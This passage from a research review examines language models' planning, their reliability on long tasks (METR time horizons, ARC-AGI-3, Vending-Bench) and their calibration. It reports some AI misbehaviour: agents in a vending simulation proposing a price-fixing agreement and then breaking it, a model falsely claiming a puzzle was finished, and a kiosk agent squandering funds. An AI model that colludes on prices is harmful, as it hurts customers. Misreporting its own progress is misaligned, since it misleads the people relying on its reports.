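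Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which Claude Opus wrote. The reply made three main objections:

- The full list of moves can exceed the number of tokens a model may write. Some models had even written that they were stopping to keep the answer short.
- Some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, this is impossible, yet the test counted every answer as a failure.
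- When Lawsen asked models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of moves, they nearly always succeeded. (He ran only a few trials.)

The second objection was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases from a revised version of their paper. But they pointed out that models mostly failed with three or more pairs, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves.

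The first objection explains less. Lawsen estimated ten tokens per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, but most models failed before nine. He suggested that they were ending their answers before the limit forced them to. But with eight disks, according to Shojaee and colleagues, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, and stopping early does not explain an illegal move. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with seven disks. The model made 22 correct moves, tried to put disk 5 on top of disk 3, and stopped at line 63 of a 127-move solution, stating that all the disks had arrived.

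The programs show that the models could state the method, although they may have memorised it, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. Supplying the method also made no difference. Together, these findings suggest that the models mostly failed at execution. Success rates can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would finish five disks in about 73% of attempts but eight disks in only 8%. The results are good evidence that these models could not follow a simple procedure for hundreds of steps, but weak evidence about whether they could find a plan.

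### What the replications found

To avoid long answers, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, later asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at around eight disks, so answer length can't have been the whole explanation. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and struggled from four disks. They usually made legal moves, but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

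The results for River Crossing were very different. When the researchers used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve them with as many as 100 pairs, which takes about 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three.

The size of a puzzle is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty. With a boat for four, one pair can stay aboard and ferry the others across one pair at a time, so a solver only has to find and repeat a simple pattern. With five pairs and a boat for three, very few sequences work, and the solver has to search for one. The Apple researchers measured difficulty mainly by the number of moves, and by that measure a long routine is harder than a short puzzle with many dead ends.

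### Language models against planning programs

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that models can now find plans. It tests models on 360 newly generated problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld, Sokoban (a game about pushing boxes through a warehouse) and running lifts. The problems are far harder than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. The models could not use tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

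For comparison, the researchers ran three planning programs, including two winners from the 2023 competition, for up to 30 minutes per problem. The table shows how many of the 360 problems each solved, first with ordinary names and then with random strings in their place.

| Solver | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |
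| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planning program) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 still showed the old pattern and solved nothing without familiar names. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems when the names were disguised. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the disguised domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, so it may have drawn on what it knew about them. But it never recognised the other four, where it solved just seven fewer problems in total, so memory of familiar domains can't explain how well it did there. Some of the models' plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729.

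Gemini's lead over the planning programs is small and depends on the choice of domains. It solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches, compared with 23 for Scorpion Maidu, but only 16 of 45 about planetary rovers, compared with 31. Using the best of the three programs for each domain would have solved 253 problems, more than Gemini did. The programs ran on a single processor core and typically took seconds, while the models needed large clusters of specialised chips. Any working plan counted as a solution. Corrêa and colleagues say that planning programs still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

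None of these results covers the strongest models of late 2026. Epoch AI reported that the best models have recently succeeded at Slay the Spire. This suggests further progress, since early choices in that game affect much later fights. But the game involves chance and hidden information, so it isn't a test of classical planning.

### Straight corridors

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, January 2026) seems to contradict these results. The benchmark reduces Sokoban to a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between, so the only sensible plan is to keep moving in the same direction. Yet DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B became less accurate once a solution needed more than about 25 moves, and they nearly always failed in the longest corridors. The researchers suggest that there is a fundamental limit on how far ahead models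 can plan.

Monti and colleagues' own analysis supports a simpler explanation, that the models miscounted, and they consider this the main cause of the errors. The models saw the corridor as a row or column of text characters and had to give exactly the right number of moves, so a model that misjudged the length by one scored nothing. Corrêa and colleagues used formal descriptions that name every object, so a model doesn't have to count blank spaces. GPT-5 solved 15 of 45 full Sokoban problems in that form, though it is a larger model than GPT-5-mini.

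Some of the models' behaviour does suggest poor planning. In long corridors they often repeated the same move or line of reasoning until they ran out of tokens, and some plans put the player on the goal as if the box weren't there. But the models kept increasing their reasoning as the corridors got longer, so the decline in effort that Shojaee and colleagues observed near the point of failure doesn't always happen.

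### Short-sighted first steps

The plan in the three-block example fails because its first steps look like progress, not because of miscounting. Stacking B on C achieves half the goal immediately, whereas taking C off A achieves none of it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that language models tend to make this kind of mistake because step-by-step reasoning selects whichever action looks best at the moment, and that they rarely recover from a bad early choice.

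They tested this on questions that a model answers by following links through a network of facts, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. Some first links looked relevant but led away from the answer. The researchers compared four ways of choosing a link:

| Method | Took a misleading first link | Recovered after its first error |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best-looking link | 55.6% | 5.4% |
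| Keep several promising paths (beam search) | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Look a short way ahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% |

FLARE, the researchers' own method, simulates several possible continuations, usually three steps long. The model compares where they lead, and the software uses these judgements to update the scores of the first steps. The agent then takes only one step before repeating the process, so it can change course. Beam search, which keeps several paths open, did not prevent bad starts because it still ranks the paths by how good they look so far.

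The simpler methods all did equally well when the researchers forced the correct first step, and all failed when the first step was a misleading one. This is good evidence that the first choice caused much of the difference. On one set of questions, FLARE raised average accuracy from 59.8% to 71.8%.

The broader claim, that reasoning is not planning, is less convincing. Wang and colleagues prove that choosing each step by its immediate appeal can lead to arbitrarily bad results, but the proof only applies to models that choose this way. A model that writes "if I stack B on C, I can't reach A" before it acts is already looking ahead. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o models, which developers had not trained to reason at length like this. On simulated household tasks, an agent that was trained with rewards for success and reasoned before acting completed 77.4%, compared with 77.8%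 for an agent using FLARE. Training can apparently provide much of the same benefit as FLARE.

### Should outside software check the plan?

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which built PlanBench, has long argued that language models should propose plans and other software should verify them. In what the group calls an LLM-Modulo system, the model writes a plan and a checker runs through the actions. If the plan fails, the model tries again, and the user receives only a plan that has passed. For the three-block problem, a checker could report that the hand can't pick up A because A is not clear. With a reliable checker, pass@k is the measure that matters, as it is for computer-checked proofs.

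Valmeekam and colleagues report that this approach had already reached 82% on some of PlanBench's Blocksworld problems with models older than o1. They also recommend having the model translate a request into a formal description, which a planning program then solves. One such program, Fast Downward, solved all 600 PlanBench problems in about a quarter of a second each. o1-preview took about 40 seconds per problem and cost $42 per hundred.

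The opposing view is that a model trained to reason already searches for a plan as it writes, so it may not need a separate program to do the searching. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues describe reasoning models as searchers tuned by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Kambhampati's group made a similar guess about o1, comparing it to AlphaGo, the Go program that learned to search through possible moves.

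*Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can learn at least part of this skill. Training examples usually contain only the successful solution, so a model never sees how to abandon a bad idea. The researchers had small models explore problems while a checker marked the dead ends, then trained them to return to the last point from which they could still succeed. Their success rate on Blocksworld problems was 13 percentage points higher than that of models trained on correct solutions alone. The improvement was 73 points on a maze-like task where the model discovers dead ends only by reaching them.

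That doesn't show that leading models plan by searching. Gemini's reasoning in Corrêa and colleagues' study often used known recipes, such as putting all the blocks on the table first. The repeated moves in SokoBench also look more like wandering than systematic search. But Gemini's results rule out the strong claim that language models can't plan without help, whatever method they use.

Checkers are now needed mainly because users can't be sure a model's plan is correct, and less because models lack the ability to plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems, and without a checker, a user would have no sure way to tell which of its plans were faulty. Even training a model to search, as Beresnev and colleagues did, requires a checker to identify dead ends.

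However, a checker depends on an accurate description of the problem. Monti and colleagues had GPT-5-mini translate each corridor into a formal description and pass it to a planning program, but accuracy improved only modestly. Seven of the 320 attempts had errors in the formal language, so the program nearly always had a valid problem to solve. But the model had often described a corridor of the wrong length, and the program returned a correct plan for that corridor instead of the real one.

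## Can models stay on course through a long task?

An agent with a correct plan still has to carry it out, which may take hundreds of steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, noted in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. Models have improved quickly since then. In August 2025, GPT-5 could complete about half of software tasks that take a person a little over two hours, and GPT-6 Astra now does about as well on tasks that take a working week. Success at that length depends heavily on what the harness lets the model remember.

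### How small errors add up

Suppose that each step of a task succeeds with probability p, that the steps are independent and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing n steps is then p^n. The number of steps H at which this chance falls to a chosen level s is:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success rate per step | Steps until the chance of success is 80% | Steps until it is 50% |
|---|---|---|
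| 99% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.5% | 45 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

Halving an agent's error rate per step doubles the length of task it can complete. Raising its accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would hardly change its score on a test of single steps, but would let it complete tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that scores on short questions can level off while the length of task a model can complete keeps growing exponentially.

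Real agents repair some of their mistakes. If an agent goes wrong on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine in ten of those errors, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of success falls to half after 693 steps instead of 69. Claude could finish the Bun rewrite despite thousands of compiler errors because the compiler and the tests identified what to fix. Errors are harder to repair when nothing signals them, and some are impossible to repair, such as paying the wrong supplier.

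Errors can also cause further errors. An agent that misreads a requirement at step 10 may carry out the next 40 steps perfectly and still produce the wrong thing. An agent's chance of success may fall more slowly or more quickly than p^n, depending on which effect is stronger.

### When a model's own mistakes mislead it

Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure execution alone, so they chose a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If the total is 50 and "river" stands for −30, the correct answer is 20.

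The researchers first tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), without letting them write out their working. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. For a model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would take 69 turns. Larger models lasted longer, although most of the smaller ones could already do a single step almost perfectly.

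The models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so the assumption of a constant p was wrong. Two possible causes were the growing length of the conversation and the wrong answers it contained. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even with a completely correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length itself has some effect. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more wrong answers. They call this second effect self-conditioning, and suggest that it occurs because models are trained to continue text in a likely way, and a list full of wrong totals is most likely to continue with another wrong total. For models with more than 200 billion parameters, length had almost no effect over 100 turns, but their own errors still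 made later answers less accurate.

Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. This may be because their training rewards correct answers instead of likely text, or because the software removes their reasoning from earlier turns, so they approach each turn afresh. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that don't reason before answering, which supports the second explanation. Telling those models to check their answers only partly solved the problem.

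Reasoning also let models take many more steps within one turn. The researchers gave each model increasingly long lists of words to add up, to find the longest it could get right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without writing out its working, even the 670-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 could not get beyond six.

Sinha and colleagues argue that people have mistaken failures of execution for failures of reasoning, including in the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi. Their experiment can't settle what went wrong in that puzzle, but it shows that a model can fail at a long task even when it has the whole plan and every fact it needs. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, and an agent today would add the numbers with a program. Self-conditioning matters more for work that a program can't do, and the paper also reports it in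 simulated household tasks and online shopping.

### How much depends on memory

Deleting the history works for a running sum because the model needs only the latest total, but in most long tasks it needs to remember much more. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with 135 small, turn-based environments that resemble computer games and come without instructions. A player has to experiment to learn what each action does and what the goal is, then use that knowledge in later moves.

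ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives results for one model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders can't read, and compresses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
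|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9% (EconoTimes, 2026). The usual comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% understates the effect of the harness, because the two scores come from different effort settings. When both are run at high effort, the difference is 45 points.

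More reasoning raised the score by 24 points in the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. This is probably because a model that has lost its earlier reasoning must work out the rules again from its notes, and extra effort helps it do so. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned each game into logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state. If half of those rules are missing from the notes, the model has to experiment again. That takes more moves, which is also why the lower effort settings cost more.

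Keeping earlier text helped GPT-6 Astra because the Provider Adapter preserved the reasoning behind the model's discoveries. In the running-sum experiment, the earlier text harmed the models because Sinha and colleagues had filled it with wrong answers that the models didn't need. A harness that kept faulty reasoning might also do harm.

Which score is more relevant depends on how the model is run. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it clearly has the ability. But a company whose software discards the model's reasoning after each request should expect a score closer to the lower one. The results don't show how much of the gain came from preserving the reasoning and how much from compressing the conversation, because the two harnesses differ in both.

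### Measuring tasks in human time

Counting steps works for sums and games, but there is no obvious way to count the steps in debugging a program. METR instead measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it would succeed half the time. The horizon does not measure how long the agent itself works, which is usually several times shorter.

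METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark them. For most of them, METR paid professionals to attempt the task and averaged the times of those who succeeded. The agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In terms of human time t, the curve has the form:

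P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the task length at which P is 0.8, is h / 4^(1/b).

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. These two figures give a curve with a b of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete 89% of ten-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks, and its 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

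### What the gap between 50% and 80% means

If agents failed at a constant rate, as in the p^n model, the 50% horizon would always be 3.1 times the 80% horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8). For GPT-5 it was 5.5 times as long. In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at just over one hour, a ratio of almost 14. Success therefore falls more gradually with task length than the p^n model predicts, and an agent with a very long 50% horizon may still fail on a fair number of short tasks.

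This is partly because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for a model. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. It therefore succeeds or fails fairly consistently on many two-hour tasks, but the user doesn't know in advance which to expect.

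The 80% horizon matters more when failures would go undetected. On the February figures, someone who needed Claude Opus 4.6 to succeed 80% of the time would have had to limit it to tasks of about an hour.

According to a press report on METR's November update, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is round, but it is the best available estimate of the newest models' 50% time horizon.

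The latest estimate of the 80% horizon is indirect. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts scores on Epoch's capability index into time horizons and gets 26.7 hours for the best model on September 1. This is probably too high. If the 50% horizon is about 40 hours, it would be only 1.5 times the 80% horizon. That ratio is much lower than for any of the earlier models above, and half what even a constant error rate would give.

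Naam's main point is that 80% horizons are much shorter for work inside AI companies. The 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's estimate of about 9 minutes. When Naam compares the same models instead of using the best one available, the ratios are still 33 and 41.

Part of this difference may come from how people time the tasks. METR's professionals are new to each project, so a repair that takes an experienced employee 12 minutes could take them hours. If the companies' estimates are based on people who know the code, the two scales aren't comparable. But METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work, with complete instructions and a clear criterion for success. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running tests on it. So the benchmark horizons probably overstate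 what an agent can do unaided in an ordinary job, though perhaps not by a factor of 33.

### Where the measurement runs out

Measuring a model's horizon requires tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and by early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that models failed. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. In March, after METR had corrected a mistake in its calculations, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy" (quoted in Understanding AI). METR later warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

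In the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. One new task is to design an evaluation of AI models. METR's staff did not consider any of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a week therefore applies to software tasks with a checkable result, not to every kind of work that takes a week.

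The human times are uncertain too, which affects individual horizon estimates more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in each task's time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. The latest estimate, a working week, could then be anything from about two working days to more than two working weeks. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

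Even the trend is hard to translate into ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. It found that tasks taking between two and 30 minutes were all nearly equally difficult for models, and that difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though METR's chart shows both as a tenfold gain.

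A model's time horizon also depends on how much reasoning it can write out. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's 50% horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison with a working week, but the gap is large enough to suggest that models rely on written reasoning for long tasks as well as for arithmetic.

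### Repeated runs and unfinished work

GPT-4o sometimes failed customer-service tasks in τ-bench that it had completed in another attempt. Programming agents are now much more consistent. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1 three times on each of 21 programming tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites. The agent succeeded in 58 of 63 runs (92%) and completed 20 of the 21 tasks at least once.

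One task accounts for three of the five failed runs, because the agent never completed it. The other two failures were on either one task or two, so the agent completed 18 or 19 of the tasks in all three runs. From these totals, pass^3 is between 86% and 90%, compared with 78% if the failures had been independent. As in Humanity's First Exam, most of the failures were on a task that the model could not do at all. However, the tasks were short, with a median time of 5.4 minutes per run.

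Results are much weaker on Google's test of Android programming. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra fully solved 28.0% of the test's 30 tasks, averaged over several runs, according to Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*. But the average run got 82.2% of the way to a complete solution. If successful runs count as 100%, the failed runs averaged about 75%.

The error model helps explain how both figures can be true. If a task has six separate requirements and the agent meets each one 82% of the time, it will meet all six only about 30% of the time. With just 30 tasks, the margin of error is wide (13% to 42%). Even so, an agent that usually stops short of a complete solution is a different problem from one that goes wrong early. A developer may be able to finish an incomplete solution quickly if the missing part is easy to find.

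### Running a business for a year

Simulations can test whether an agent keeps to a goal for far longer than a programming task lasts. In Vending-Bench 2, by the company Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. The score is the money the agent has at the end, averaged over five runs.

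A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, but the model's context holds only about the latest 69,000 tokens, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. The model has tools for notes and reminders, but it will eventually lose any delivery date or supplier's promise that it doesn't write down.

In an earlier set of results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged $7,204 and GPT-5.4 averaged $6,144. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that three newer models ran competing machines on the same street in August 2026, and Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging $11,182. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy without competitors could make about $63,000 in a year. The models earned far less than that, but not necessarily because they lost track of the business. An agent can follow its goal all year and still earn little if it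 chooses poor products or accepts high prices.

Contradictions can also be hard to interpret. In the competition, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that the three models agree on a minimum price, and soon afterwards sold below it. It may have forgotten the agreement, or it may have been pursuing its goal of making money by undercutting partners who kept their prices high.

Futurism describes a clearer case of drift, from an experiment in a newspaper's offices in which one AI agent ran a real kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. The agent running the kiosk started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. We can't tell from these purchases whether it had stopped trying to make a profit or had a bad idea of how to make one.

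A final balance can't distinguish between these causes, but a test with a fixed rule could. A tester could tell the agent on the first day that no order may exceed $200, then use a program to count violations each month. If violations became more common over the year, the agent would be losing track of the rule. A steady rate from the first week would suggest that the agent never followed the rule reliably. Repeating the test with a reminder before each order would show whether better memory was enough to fix the problem.

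## Does a model's confidence match how often it is right?

Someone who has no way to check a model's answers has to decide which ones to trust. The model's confidence can help if it is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. On difficult factual questions, models are often much too confident, and the training that makes them more useful tends to increase their overconfidence. But systems built for forecasting now predict real events about as accurately as the best human forecasters.

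### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate. If it gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 of them are right, the gap is 20 points. To score a whole test, researchers usually sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

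ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, and N is the total. If the same model gave another 100 answers with 60% confidence and got 60 right, its ECE would be 0.10, or 10 points.

Even a well-calibrated model's confidence can be useless for finding its mistakes. Finding them requires discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 when confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and 1 when it separates them perfectly.

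Consider two invented models that each get 70 of 100 questions right:

| Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 95% when right, 85% when wrong | 0.29 | 1 | 0.22 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer the same confidence, so a user can't tell which 30 to check. The second is badly overconfident, yet a user who noticed the pattern could catch every mistake. Relabelling "85%" as "almost certainly wrong" would fix the second model, but no relabelling would help a user find the first model's mistakes.

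The last column is the Brier score, the mean of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out. Someone who believes an event has probability q but states p can expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is lowest when p equals q, so stating the probability you believe gives the best expected score.

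The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so these two models get nearly the same score. A forecaster can also get a low score without knowing anything about any particular event. If only 10% of events happen, always saying 10% scores 0.09. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares models' scores with the score from always stating the base rate.

### Three sources of confidence

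The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer. On a multiple-choice test, this is the probability of the chosen letter. For longer answers, the probability also depends on wording, because it may be split among several ways to phrase the same fact. If the model writes out its working first, it will assign near-certain probability to whatever answer the working reached, even if the working is wrong. Many companies also don't show users these probabilities.

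Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question repeatedly and see how often its answers agree. If it gives the same answer eight times out of ten, its confidence is 80%. This works with any chatbot, but asking ten times takes ten times as much compute, and it can't reveal mistakes that the model makes every time. Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on Humanity's First Exam were of that kind.

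The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it how sure it is. The number it gives is part of the generated text and may not match the probabilities inside the network.

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that large models' token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on such questions after it had learned to predict text, but less so after further training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats this decline after further training as a general pattern. It also cites a finding that chatbots are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the same answer comes from the user.

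### How stated confidence compares

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) compared token probabilities with stated confidence in four models. The test used 1,000 obscure four-option factual questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. The models had to give only the number of an option and were not asked to reason first.

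In the first phase, the models had to answer every question. The researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to the option it chose. They then showed the model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence by picking one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

They also adjusted each model's token probabilities after measuring its overconfidence on a separate set of 1,000 questions. The method, called temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. GPT-4o's constant was 4.1, which would lower a confidence of 98% to about 72% if there were only two options.

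| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, raw token probability | ECE, adjusted token probability | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

Stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.16 to 0.27, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for token probabilities, but only the token probabilities had been adjusted. Adjusting stated confidence as well reduced its error to between 0.001 and 0.032, lower than the token probabilities' error for every model.

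The difference in discrimination is harder to fix, because relabelling doesn't change the order in which answers rank. After adjustment, GPT-4o's stated confidence had an error of only 0.001, but its AUROC was still 0.55, which made it much like the invented model that always gives 70%. The prompt may have contributed to the weak results, since it described the answers as the models' own.

The other three phases tested whether models act on their confidence. In the second phase, the models could decline to answer. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, and was more likely to decline a question if its confidence had been low in the first phase. The difficulty of a question was a much weaker predictor of whether GPT-4o would decline it.

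In the third phase, the researchers changed Gemma's confidence directly. They measured how its internal activity differed between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while it answered new ones. Gemma declined 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence by the most they tried, and 7.0% when they raised it. In the fourth phase, they told all four models to decline whenever their confidence was below a given threshold, from 0 to 100%. The models declined more often at higher thresholds, but they didn't always follow the threshold accurately. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it declined half the time at a threshold of 46%.

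The third phase is the strongest evidence that confidence affects what a model does, because when the researchers changed a model's confidence, its behaviour changed accordingly. But the confidence signal that models act on isn't very accurate. Stated confidence helped predict which questions a model would decline even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities, although it was worse at picking out right answers. All four models are older or smaller than today's best, and Kumaran and colleagues cite work in which step-by-step reasoning improved calibration.

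### What each stage of training does

When a model learns to predict text, its penalty for each token in the text is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. On average, this penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, so the training encourages calibration.

Training that rewards only correct answers can make a model's token probabilities overstate how likely its answers are to be right. Suppose that, given everything a model knows, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. If the model picks A 60% of the time and B 40%, it will be right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If it always picks A, it will be right 60% of the time. Training therefore pushes the token probability of A towards 100%, although A still has only a 60% chance of being right.

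In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked this process in Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters whose developers published a version from each stage of training. They asked every version 22,267 factual questions and counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95%. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

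| Latest stage of training | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | 6.49% | 0.28% | 96% |
| Imitating example answers | 13.25% | 1.16% | 92% |
| Learning from preferences between answers | 21.29% | 2.79% | 88% |
| Learning from answers a program can check | 24.62% | 3.83% | 87% |

Answers given with at least 95% confidence should be right at least 95% of the time, but only the first version achieved this. Huang and colleagues emphasise that confident errors rose from 63 to 852, which makes the damage look worse than it was because confident right answers nearly quadrupled over the same stages.

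Further training also made repeated samples less useful for detecting errors. Huang and colleagues asked other models the same questions ten times, and the models repeated the same wrong answer in 68.4% of confident errors. A measure based on agreement among samples had an AUROC of 0.78 before further training and 0.51 afterwards, barely better than chance. However, the paper's tables contradict one another, including on whether further training raised or lowered some models' accuracy. The direction of these changes is more believable than their size, and the study covers only small open models.

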